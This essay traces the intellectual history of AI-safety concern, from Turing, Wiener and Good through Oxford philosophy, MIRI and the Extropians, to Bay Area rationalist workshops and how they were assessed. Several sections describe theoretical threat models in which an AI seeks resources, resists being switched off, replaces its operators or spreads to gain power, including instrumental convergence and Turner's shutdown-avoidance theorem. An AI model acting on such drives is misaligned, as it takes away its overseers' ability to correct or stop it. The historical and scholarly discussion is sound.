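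O'Sullivan calls the distraction "neither accidental nor benign", but Altman's public statements do not fully fit this claim about motive. In January 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". By November, when OpenAI was much closer to making a profit, he said he did not think humanity would go extinct. If he had been using fear to promote the company, he stopped when it had the most to sell. He may, however, have found fear useful for recruiting idealists and reassurance more useful for dealing with governments.

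The list of signatories to the extinction statement is also evidence against an industry-wide plot. Lovely found nearly 700 signatories, most of them academics. No Meta executives signed, nor did anyone from Amazon, Apple or IBM. However, the heads of OpenAI and the other leading AI laboratories did, so it is more reasonable to suspect those few companies.

O’Sullivan’s own history of the idea partly undermines the case for a Silicon Valley origin, because it begins with Cold War strategists at the RAND Corporation and continues with the British mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good before it reaches Yudkowsky. He also grants that the early theorists clarified questions about control and long-term risk. Many of the people he criticises would welcome two of his suggested remedies: proof of safety before a company deploys a system, and international limits on the most dangerous research.

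Diana Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It*, extends the suspicion to former employees who have become whistleblowers. It is harder to justify in their case, because people who have left a company have less reason to exaggerate its importance, though some may still own shares in it. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left a senior post at Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the risk of human extinction.

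The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the power of large technology companies, made a more modest claim in 2025. It called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that will supposedly solve everything takes priority over any particular solution. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has dismissed the climate costs of data centres, arguing that people will not coordinate to solve climate change and that AGI has a better chance of solving it. The institute adds that arguments about existential risk often have the same effect as hype about AGI and encourage the idea of an arms race with China. This could be true even if everyone who warns of the risk is sincere.

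Altman himself has supplied some evidence for it. In 2023 he credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone else to speed up AGI, by helping DeepMind get early money from the investor Peter Thiel and by influencing the decision to start OpenAI. But a warning can have this effect and still be correct. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard helped warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. He was right that the physics allowed one, and the United States then built one.

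To show that the warnings are mistaken as well as counterproductive, the AI Now Institute has to show that AI is much weaker than people fear. It cites a survey from early 2025 in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. AI has become far more capable since then, and even at the time, researchers who doubted that scaling would produce AGI could have expected another method to do so.

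### Cults and alchemists

Nathalie Maréchal, who directs policy at a Northeastern University institute on the internet and democracy, argues in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026) that the industry's leaders belong to something like a cult. Her essay opens with SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June 2026 partly on the claim that AGI was close. She sees such claims as part of a creed. Its followers believe that superintelligence will solve every human problem, so building it as fast as possible is a moral duty, and that people will then upload their minds, merge with the machines and give way to a superior species. She calls this creed TESCREAL, a label she borrows from Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. It stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. She writes that politicians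 find these ideas too bizarre to discuss, and that this leaves billionaires free to act on them at democracy's expense.

Maréchal is right that a strange belief deserves scrutiny once powerful people act on it. But the creed she describes includes a duty to build quickly, which anyone who wants to halt the development of superintelligence rejects. Her main example is Musk, who has warned about AI for years while building it. The word "cult" also usually implies a group that controls its members and makes it hard for them to leave, which may not be true of rich men with odd ideas about the future.

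Opponents of AI safety also use the word "cult", but they apply it to people who want to stop the builders of superintelligence, while Maréchal applies it to the builders. After an attack on Altman in 2026, Andreessen blamed "an apocalypse cult" for inspiring violence, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026). Yudkowsky had condemned the attack and insisted that only law could prevent extinction.

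The science writer Adam Becker offers better evidence about AI safety itself. His book *More Everything Forever* (2025) opens with Yudkowsky's hopes for the future, which include perfect health, immortality and, at the very least, a mansion with robotic servants for everybody. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025), a review of the book for Lawfare by the political scientist Henry Farrell, compares these hopes with those of the Renaissance alchemists, who also promised endless life and riches. The Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II wasted his realm's money on the alchemists.

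Becker's evidence concerns a founder of AI safety rather than a chief executive, and it shows that Yudkowsky, like the Valley's optimists, thinks AI could bring something close to paradise. AI safety also descends in part from this optimism. Lovely reports that Yudkowsky published a manifesto at seventeen in which he demanded a superintelligence that would solve humanity's problems, and he turned against the idea over the following decade.

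Yudkowsky's fear requires AI to become powerful enough to overwhelm people, but it does not depend on AI being able to abolish death. Chemistry likewise adopted techniques from alchemy without relying on the philosopher's stone. Some arguments about how much to spend on safety do depend on the grander hopes, however, because they include the enormous future population that a catastrophe would prevent.

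### Companies and researchers

Most of this evidence concerns executives and investors, but the conclusions drawn from it often cover safety researchers as well. Critics have some reason to group them together. Open Philanthropy, a foundation inspired by effective altruism and the leading funder of AI safety organisations when Lovely wrote, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, two years before OpenAI set up a for-profit arm. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, also advised Musk's company xAI. O'Sullivan argues that safety teams inside companies give moral cover to rapid development. That could be true even if a team's members shared none of their chief executive's beliefs.

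Even so, safety researchers and companies want different things. Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy, told Lovely that worrying about extinction is "a very anti-industry belief to have", because companies that build something deadly should face very strict laws. The safety field is also much smaller than the industry. Lovely cites an estimate of 400 full-time AI safety researchers in September 2022, while corporate investment in AI from 2020 to 2022 was more than $600 billion.

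Gebru and Torres deny that aligning AI with the values of Silicon Valley's engineers would make anyone safe, according to The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026). This charge applies directly to the researchers. Engineers in San Francisco may choose the values they are used to. A critic could test this by comparing the written rules that companies train their models on with what people elsewhere want. If the charge is right, alignment may not benefit everyone, but an unaligned system could still be dangerous.

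### Accepting both

Writing in Jacobin, an American socialist magazine, Lovely accepts both the complaint about capitalism and the danger that Chiang doubted. He argues that companies seeking profit leave other people to bear the damage they cause, as when they pollute rivers. Competition pushes AI companies to make their systems more capable and more independent, and to cut corners on safety. If such systems could escape control, capitalism in his view makes that more likely. Many of the people he interviewed compared corporations to superintelligences, as Chiang had, but Lovely takes the comparison as a reason to worry about both.

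His best example is Google's response to the chatbot that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology. Google declared a "code red" and rushed out a rival, Bard, over the objections of staff, some of whom had called the chatbot a pathological liar. Hendrycks doubts that good intentions matter much under this kind of pressure. Cotra goes further and says that a perfectly efficient market economy would have no place for people, because they are so much worse than machines at making money.

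Lovely discloses that he once organised a local effective altruism group and received a grant from one of the movement's funds, but readers who distrust the movement can still check his claims about competition. In a later article for Jacobin, he blamed pressure from the technology industry for the governor's veto of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. If talk of catastrophe suited the industry, it would have had less reason to fight a bill meant to prevent one.

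Lovely's account may put too much of the blame on capitalism. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet it raced to build nuclear and biological weapons, and in 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. A government seeking a military advantage could rush AI in the same way. Lovely explains well how OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which all began as independent organisations with a mission, came to depend on much larger companies for money, but this doesn't show that a state laboratory would have been more careful.

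## Oxford philosophy and other roots of AI safety outside California

The best-known early warnings about intelligent machines came from three mathematicians who worked outside California. Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, gave his on a BBC radio programme made in Manchester. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) argued that thinking machines would never die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and people should expect them to take control. He mentioned *Erewhon*, an 1872 novel by Samuel Butler, who had raised the same alarm in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. In another remark from 1951, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing considered keeping the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He did not explain why a machine would want control.

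Norbert Wiener came much closer to the modern argument. He taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) described programs that learned to play draughts by comparing the games they had won with those they had lost and changing how much weight they gave to each feature of the board. After 10 to 20 hours they could beat their programmer, who no longer fully understood how they chose their moves.

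Wiener worried about giving such machines more serious work. The machines act so fast that people may realize too late that they should have switched them off, and they pursue the goal they have, regardless of what else their owners wanted. If a bottle factory's program aims at maximum output, unsold bottles may bankrupt the owner. A machine trained on war games might win on points while destroying the country it was defending. Wiener wrote that people should therefore be sure that the purpose in the machine is "the purpose which we really desire". AI researchers now call this problem goal misspecification.

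Wiener also compared the machine to a slave. Owners want a slave to be both clever and obedient, he argued, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Thirty-five years later, Barbrook and Cameron accused Californians of dreaming of a loyal mechanical slave, which Wiener had already argued nobody should expect to get. Wiener ended by rejecting the assumption that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better.

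I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, added the idea of an intelligence explosion. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good published this in 1965, while he held research posts in Oxford, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. His opening note, which the blog post *Good 1964* reproduces, mentions a 1962 talk in California, but he gave it at a neuropsychiatric institute in Los Angeles, not in Silicon Valley.

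Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker Barrat notes that people who quote this passage usually leave out the condition. They also leave out the paper's first sentence, where Good wrote that human survival depended on building the machine early. He later changed his mind, and in a 1998 biographical note he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

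These dates show that Silicon Valley did not invent the worry, though today's researchers may have reached it independently of Turing and Wiener. In *Norbert Wiener's Paper “Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation”*, a LessWrong writer was "struck by the strong overlap" between Wiener's warnings and the forum's own, which suggests that many members had not read him. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute and also wrote on LessWrong, compiled a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) and said he had found no good idea in the old literature that was new to him.

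Good's influence is easier to trace, and it reached Yudkowsky through California. Vernor Vinge, a novelist and mathematician in San Diego, quoted Good in a 1993 essay on superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky, who grew up in Chicago, discovered the subject as a teenager by reading Vinge.

### Philosophers on extinction

The case for putting existential risk ahead of other problems relies on both a technical argument and a moral one, and the moral one comes largely from Oxford. Derek Parfit, a philosopher at All Souls College, set it out at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), though he was not writing about AI. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because civilisation is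 only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. If 1% of people survived, they could rebuild and have descendants for all that time.

In *The End of the World* (1996), John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, asked how likely human extinction was. The book surveys the dangers and defends the "doomsday argument", which Leslie credited to the astrophysicist Brandon Carter. About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the final total will be 200 billion if humanity dies out soon, or 200 trillion if it lasts. A person picked at random from everyone who ever lives is a thousand times more likely to be among the first 100 billion if the total is 200 billion. By this argument, someone who initially gave early extinction a 1% chance should raise it to about 91%.

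The arithmetic is right, but many philosophers deny that people should reason as if they had been picked at random from everyone who has ever lived or will live. Leslie himself put humanity's chance of surviving the next five centuries at about 70%.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, wrote his doctoral thesis in London on this kind of reasoning. In a 2002 paper he defined existential risks and listed badly programmed superintelligence among them. He published it in a journal originally called the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Transhumanists share the Extropians' hope of overcoming the body's limits, so even the academic strand had some contact with the people Barbrook and Cameron mocked.

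Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argued at length that superintelligent machines could be dangerous. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary (2014), the book starts from the idea that the fate of many animal species now depends more on people than on the animals themselves, and that people's fate could come to depend on machines in the same way. People have the advantage of moving first. Bostrom relied on two claims that he had defended in a 2012 paper. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a very clever machine might pursue something worthless. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some means, such as having more resources, make almost any goal easier to reach.

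Parfit helped to supervise Toby Ord's doctorate, and Ord then worked for years alongside Bostrom. Ord also helped to start effective altruism, after calculating that some health programmes in poor countries do many times more good per pound than others. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, and the chance of one caused by unaligned AI at about one in ten. He offered these figures as rough judgements, and they depend far more on his opinion of a future technology than Parfit's comparison did.

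### The institutes at Oxford and Cambridge

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Sandberg (2024), who worked there, gives its history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. James Martin, a British writer on computing, provided its first funding through a new school at the university. The institute began by studying the ethics of human enhancement, partly because the European Union was funding that work. For several years it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom.

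Bostrom's colleagues had worried about AI from the start, but it became a main research subject only after 2009, when the AI chapter of a book he was writing on existential risk grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*. The institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012 and added a programme on AI governance in 2017.

According to Sandberg's figures, about 60% of the institute's main funding between 2005 and 2016 came from Martin's school, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. Silicon Valley money became important only after *Superintelligence* had made the institute famous. Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco foundation that drew mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. These grants could help spread the institute's ideas but came too late to have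 funded their invention.

At its peak the institute had around 40 staff. From 2020 Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring or raising money, and it closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, who was a party to the dispute, blames bureaucracy. He recalls that a colleague jokingly defined a unit called "the Oxford" as 308 emails, the number it took to get access to one small grant. By the time the institute closed, the governance programme had left the university and become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

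Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which started in 2012, is partly an offshoot of the American movement. Its first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was an administrator from the Oxford institute. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. Price became interested after sharing a taxi in Copenhagen with Tallinn, who told him that he was more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease. Tallinn had become worried by reading Yudkowsky. In the winter of 2010, he and another donor to Yudkowsky's institute offered to match up to $125,000 in gifts to it, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

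Rees came to the subject through Pugwash, a series of conferences at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He had long been involved in it when, in *Our Final Century* (2003), he gave civilisation no better than even odds of lasting until 2100. Pugwash grew out of a manifesto that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued in London in 1955. The conferences were part of a wider movement of scientists who, after Hiroshima, felt responsible for what governments did with their work. The movement also included Wiener, who in 1947 publicly refused to send one of his papers to an engineer who worked on guided missiles. His 1960 article began as a lecture to a committee on science and human welfare.

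At Oxford, Bostrom's researchers held seminars in rooms named after Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, two Soviet officers who may each have prevented a nuclear war. California is also part of this tradition of averting disaster. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar to agree limits on genetic engineering, and AI researchers deliberately chose the same place in 2017 to agree principles for their own field.

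### Lugano, London and Berkeley

DeepMind, now part of Google, grew out of European academic research. Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist at a research institute in Lugano, Switzerland, developed a mathematical model of an ideal agent around 2000. Shane Legg, a New Zealander, wrote his doctorate with him, and in 2007 the two proposed a formal measure of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

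Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler ones counting for more. Nobody can calculate K in general, so this is a definition rather than a usable test. But it fits Bostrom's orthogonality thesis well, because an agent scores highly by earning reward, whether or not what it does to earn it is good for people. Legg's 2008 thesis ended with a discussion of how dangerous such a powerful machine might be.

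Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. That summer Legg and Hassabis went to San Francisco to seek funding. Both spoke at a conference held by Yudkowsky's institute, where they got to know Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind. In January 2011 Hassabis went to Oxford to discuss the risks of AI at the Oxford institute's first conference on the subject. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

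Stuart Russell is hard to place in either the Oxford or the Californian tradition. He is English, studied physics at Oxford, took his doctorate at Stanford and has taught at Berkeley since 1986. He wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig, who worked at Google, and its third edition, published in December 2009, was the first to cite Yudkowsky. In 2013 Russell gave the keynote at a conference in Oxford on the philosophy of AI. He founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, with $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026). Wiener's influence on him is explicit, since he often quotes Wiener's sentence about the purpose in the machine when he explains the problem.

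### The Extropians and the move to the Bay Area

The Extropians' mailing list is the best evidence for a Californian origin. Max More, an Oxford graduate who had moved to Los Angeles, started the magazine *Extropy* with a friend in 1988, and the list followed in 1991. Muehlhauser's timeline describes hundreds of discussions on the list in which members proposed ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later developed in public. According to the timeline, historians cannot easily tell who first thought of which idea because subscribers had agreed to keep the early years' discussions private.

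Scott Alexander, in his reply to Chiang, was right that the technology industry took up the worry late. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky had both written for this list, so they did not come to the worry separately in Oxford and Chicago. Members lived in many countries, and Bostrom soon wanted something broader than the Extropians' libertarianism. In 1998 he and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang 2024) traces the field's concern with existential risk to both cybernetics and transhumanism. There is more evidence for the link to transhumanism, because it connects people who knew and answered one another, whereas the link to Wiener is often only a resemblance.

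Yudkowsky also met Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, through the list. In July 2000 they and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Atlanta. The institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, admits that its original goal was to speed up the arrival of AI smarter than people. It says Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that such a machine might not share human values.

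He therefore changed his mind before the institute moved to the Bay Area on 2 February 2005. Over the following winter Thiel matched $100,000 of donations, and in February 2006 joined its board of advisers. The institute's first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford that May. Yudkowsky found money, an audience and recruits in California, but he had formed his main fear before he arrived.

Even LessWrong, which many outsiders think of as a Bay Area institution, has partly English origins. In November 2006 the Oxford institute helped launch the group blog *Overcoming Bias*, where Yudkowsky wrote many of his best-known essays alongside the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky used those essays to start LessWrong in 2009.

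### Where safety researchers work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, roughly 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work. It lists employers without their locations, but most of the large ones are easy to place. The ten largest technical employers had 287 staff in total. Of these, 158 worked for six organisations based mainly in the Bay Area, including Anthropic, the testing organisation METR and Stanford's safety centre. Another 99 worked for three organisations based in London: the British government's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research. The remaining 30 worked for Apart Research, which operates largely online.

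| Ten largest technical employers, by main base | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area (6) | 158 | 55% |
| London (3) | 99 | 34% |
| Mostly online (1) | 30 | 10% |

Policy work is much less concentrated in California. The four largest employers on that list, all in Europe, are the European Union's AI Office, GovAI, a Cambridge research centre and the AI Security Institute (counting only its governance staff). Together they had 140 of the 500 people.

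These numbers are rough. A researcher at Russell's centre commented that it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that the count missed Chinese groups and many academics. A commenter from the Cambridge research centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 people worked on the relevant questions. Both corrections would change the proportions, and a better count of Chinese researchers would reduce California's share. Failure First's *AI Safety Organisations*, an unsigned directory, lists 117 organisations in 16 countries, including at least one whose safety work was unconfirmed.

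The Bay Area still attracts people from elsewhere. UK AISI opened an office in San Francisco to hire "more top talent" and to work with its American counterpart and the wider research community (*Announcing our San Francisco office*). GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) instead describes plans to expand in Washington, where its researchers can talk to legislators.

The subject of AI safety work has changed along with its location. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* classifies 67% of the events it records from 2005 to 2013 as foundations and strategy, a category that includes philosophy, compared with 6% from 2024 to mid-2026. The earlier figure comes from only nine events, but the decline is clear enough. Most technical safety work now involves experiments on large models, so researchers have good reason to live near the companies that own those models.

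### How one idea travelled

The idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek resources started as a claim about survival. By 1970 Good had moved to Virginia, and he warned that people could not rely on switching off a dangerous machine. The machine might recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid and later replace them with robots. In Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*, a program from a Canadian university learns to protect itself and spreads to other computers to gain power. The MIT researcher Marvin Minsky is said to have imagined a machine that, when asked to prove a theorem, takes over the Earth's resources to build computers.

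In his 2002 paper, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Yudkowsky had discussed a similar catastrophe in 2001, when his institute was in Atlanta. The two men had been on the same mailing list, so either could have picked up the example from the other or from someone else there.

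The first full general argument seems to have come from California, where Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist in Palo Alto, published "The Basic AI Drives" in 2008. He argued that almost any goal gives a system a reason to gather resources and to avoid being switched off, since it achieves nothing once it is off. His reasoning relied on the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two immigrants from Central Europe, had worked out in Princeton in the 1940s. In Oxford, Bostrom built on Omohundro's work in a 2012 paper and gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. The Singularity Institute explained more plainly that the danger came from indifference rather than malice, because an AI might take scarce resources that people need to survive and use them for something else. Russell later illustrated the point about survival with a joke that a robot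 cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead.

In 2021 Alexander Turner, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and four colleagues proved a version of the claim. Suppose a machine can reach one outcome if it lets people switch it off and three others if it stays on. If the four outcomes are given random rewards, the best one will be among the three in 75% of cases, so most sets of rewards favour staying on. The proof assumes random rewards and agents that choose perfectly, whereas developers choose rewards deliberately and train real systems imperfectly. Turner has since warned against treating the theorem as a prediction about real systems.

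## Bay Area self-improvement culture and rationalist training

The human potential movement was a loose network of therapists, teachers and retreat centres that set out in the 1960s to help healthy people live more fully. Its best-known centre was the Esalen Institute, which two Stanford graduates, Michael Murphy and Dick Price, opened in 1962 at Big Sur, California. In 2012, rationalists in Berkeley started the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that runs residential workshops on how to think. One of its founders, Anna Salamon, wrote in *Comment reply* (2022) that CFAR had run into much the same trouble as self-help movements since the 1960s.

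### Esalen, encounter groups and est

Many guests at Esalen joined encounter groups. A dozen or so strangers sat in a circle with a leader, often for a whole weekend, and told one another what they felt, including what they disliked about each other. Leaders discouraged small talk and theorising. If a man said he was fine, the others might tell him he looked furious, and the leader might urge him to shout. People hoped that dropping their social masks would make them feel more alive and bring them closer to others.

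Werner Erhard, a former salesman, turned this kind of experience into a mass product. In 1971 he launched est (Erhard Seminars Training) in San Francisco. About 250 people at a time spent some sixty hours over two weekends in a hotel ballroom. They gave up their watches, stayed seated until the trainer allowed a break, and listened to him say that their lives did not work. They did guided exercises with their eyes closed and stood up to describe their problems to the whole room. By the end, many said they had "got it", meaning roughly that they now saw themselves as responsible for everything in their experience. Erhard promised that problems people had struggled with for years would then clear up by themselves.

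Hundreds of thousands of people took est before Erhard replaced it in 1984 with a gentler course called the Forum. That year he also started a consulting firm that sold his methods to companies. Computer researchers took est too, including Douglas Engelbart, who had invented the mouse at the Stanford Research Institute and later joined est's board.

### What CFAR taught

CFAR's classic workshop lasted four and a half days. About 25 guests shared a large house with the instructors, took classes, practised in pairs and talked over meals and into the evening. Between 2012 and 2020 CFAR charged $3,900 and ran about sixty retreats of four days or more, according to *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025). Guests listed their "bugs", the things in their lives they wanted to fix, and tried each technique on them.

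In goal factoring, a person takes something they already do and works out what it is for. LessWrong's *Goal Factoring* gives the example of someone who goes to the gym for exercise and browses Facebook for company, and who would get both by playing tennis with a friend. *Goal Factoring* in CFAR's handbook gives a harder case, in which a teacher wondered whether he could stop grading. He listed six purposes that grading served and looked for other ways to meet them all, while accepting that grading might be the best way.

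Eugene Gendlin, a philosopher and psychotherapist at the University of Chicago, developed Focusing. He had studied recordings of therapy sessions and found that clients who paused to search for words, attending to a vague bodily sense of their problem, tended to do better than those who talked fluently about it. Someone who can't decide about a job offer might sit quietly until she notices a tightness in her chest, then try out words for it. She might find that "scared" doesn't fit but "trapped" does, and feel some relief. She has learned something about why she was hesitating, but not whether the job would trap her.

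Double crux is a way for two people to handle a disagreement. *Double Crux*, Sabien's chapter in the same handbook, defines a crux as a belief that would change someone's mind about the main question if it turned out to be wrong. A double crux is one that both people share. Sabien suggests school uniforms as an example topic.

1. Maya thinks schools should require uniforms and Tom thinks they should not. They begin by making the question concrete, so they ask whether one particular local school should introduce a uniform next year.
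2. Each writes down reasons. Maya's are that uniforms reduce bullying, save parents money and look smart. Tom's are that they cost money, restrict self-expression and do nothing about bullying.
3. Each goes through the list asking, "If I learned this was false, would I change my mind?" Maya would still want uniforms if they looked scruffy or cost more. She would give up the idea if they had no effect on bullying. Tom would put up with the cost and the restriction if uniforms really did protect children.
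4. They now have a double crux. Both accept that the school should have uniforms if they prevent bullying, and should not if they don't.
5. They check it by imagining the answer. Maya pictures a convincing study which finds that uniforms make no difference. If she still wants them, she has another reason that she has not mentioned, perhaps a fondness for her own old school, and they go round again.
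6. If the crux holds, they look for evidence about bullying.

Sabien counts the exercise as a success once both people agree on the if-then statements, even if they never settle the original question. The chapter mentions Aumann's agreement theorem, under which ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot keep disagreeing. People are not ideal reasoners, and Sabien acknowledges that nobody had formally studied whether double crux works. One reader objected that the method encourages people to search their own heads for answers. The reader had watched rationalists with no medical training use double crux to argue about whether a surgeon was cutting correctly, when they could have checked a textbook.

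### Where the techniques came from

CFAR drew its account of people's thinking errors from cognitive psychology. Kahneman and Tversky had documented errors such as underestimating how long a project will take and letting an irrelevant number sway an estimate. The psychologist Keith Stanovich argued that intelligence tests do not measure how well people avoid such errors, which suggested that even clever people could benefit from training.

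Some of CFAR's remedies came from psychology experiments too. In trigger-action planning, a participant ties an intention to a cue, for example by planning to take the stairs when they see the lift. Psychologists call this an implementation intention and have tested it many times. In "Murphyjitsu", a participant imagines that a plan has already failed and asks what went wrong, which management researchers call a premortem.

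An older influence is general semantics, developed by Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer who had settled in the United States. In *Science and Sanity* (1933), he argued that people get into trouble by confusing words with the things they describe. He taught students to attach dates to names as a reminder that Smith in 1933 is not quite the same as Smith in 1920. The rationalists adopted Korzybski's vocabulary more than his exercises. His slogan "the map is not the territory" reached many later readers through science fiction, and Yudkowsky's collected essays open with a volume called *Map and Territory*.

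Focusing came from therapy, and so did CFAR's habit of treating emotions as a source of information. In CFAR's "internal double crux", a participant holds a conversation between two conflicting parts of the self. The technique closely resembles a therapy exercise, but Salamon says she developed it partly by thinking about how mathematicians read proofs. Mathematicians may accept that each step is valid and still argue with themselves until the result feels obvious.

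Very little of this began in California. Gendlin worked in Chicago, Korzybski founded his institute there, and Kahneman and Tversky began their collaboration in Jerusalem. The CFAR workshop is closer to Esalen, since it took people away from their normal lives for several days of unusually frank conversation meant to change them. Religious retreats do the same, so the resemblance does not prove that CFAR copied Esalen.

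### Whether the workshops worked

CFAR tried harder than most self-help organisations to find out whether its workshops worked. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* reports that CFAR surveyed 196 people about a week before their workshop and again roughly a year later, when 135 of them replied. The study had no control group, because that would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and making them wait a year.

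Of the 24 measures, 13 improved by a statistically significant amount, compared with about one expected by chance. The study reports its results as effect sizes, where 0.3 means that an average participant a year after the workshop would have ranked at the 62nd percentile of the group before it.

| Measure | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 |
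| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 |
| Happiness | 0.19 |
| Income | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Hours worked | −0.10 (not significant) |

Keys checked whether missing replies could explain the results. Even if none of the people who never replied had changed, the largest effect would still be about 0.31. When CFAR followed up with non-respondents from two workshops and raised the response rate from 77% to 88%, the average improvement among attendees of those workshops matched that of the whole sample. Ageing does not explain the results either, since conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 a year among people in their twenties.

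It is harder to know how far to trust what participants reported about themselves. CFAR had taught them to plan for obstacles and make use of their emotions, so they knew which answers CFAR would like. Keys therefore placed less weight on those two results, which include the largest effects in the study. People may also sign up for a workshop when their lives are going badly and then recover without its help. Keys asked five staff members whether participants tended to arrive at a low point, and on average they guessed not.

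The study found no change in cognitive biases. In one question, taken from research by Stanovich and a colleague, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married, George is not, and participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she is unmarried Jack is looking at her. Before the workshop, 34% of those asked answered correctly, and afterwards 43% did, a difference that could be due to chance. Only half the participants answered each bias question at each stage, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement. But the study's positive findings are mostly about mood, motivation and confidence, which the human potential movement also promised to improve.

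CFAR had run a small randomised trial in 2012, which found gains in emotional stability and in people's belief that they could handle problems. The trial had few participants and many measures, so some of those gains could have been luck. A study of the Forum, est's successor, shows why a comparison group matters. In 1989 a team led by the psychologist Jeffrey Fisher compared people who took the Forum with similar people who had not, and found almost no lasting effect, good or bad.

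### The turn towards AI risk

CFAR was connected with AI from the start. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* quotes an account of CFAR's origins in which Salamon, then working at Yudkowsky's institute, volunteered in 2011 to find out how to help people think clearly about AI risk. In public, CFAR taught rationality for whatever purpose its participants had in mind. In December 2016, *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* announced that the organization would concentrate on people working on existential risk. CFAR argued that poor collective thinking hindered this work more than a shortage of supporters did, and said it would help people think without telling them what to conclude.

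Several readers doubted that CFAR could keep the two apart. One reader, who had enjoyed a workshop, was willing to attend partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI. Another feared that guests would feel pressure to accept the community's view of AI instead of thinking it through. A donor decided to stop giving, believing that staff who worked and socialised almost entirely with people worried about AI would be tempted to teach only the methods of reasoning that supported that worry.

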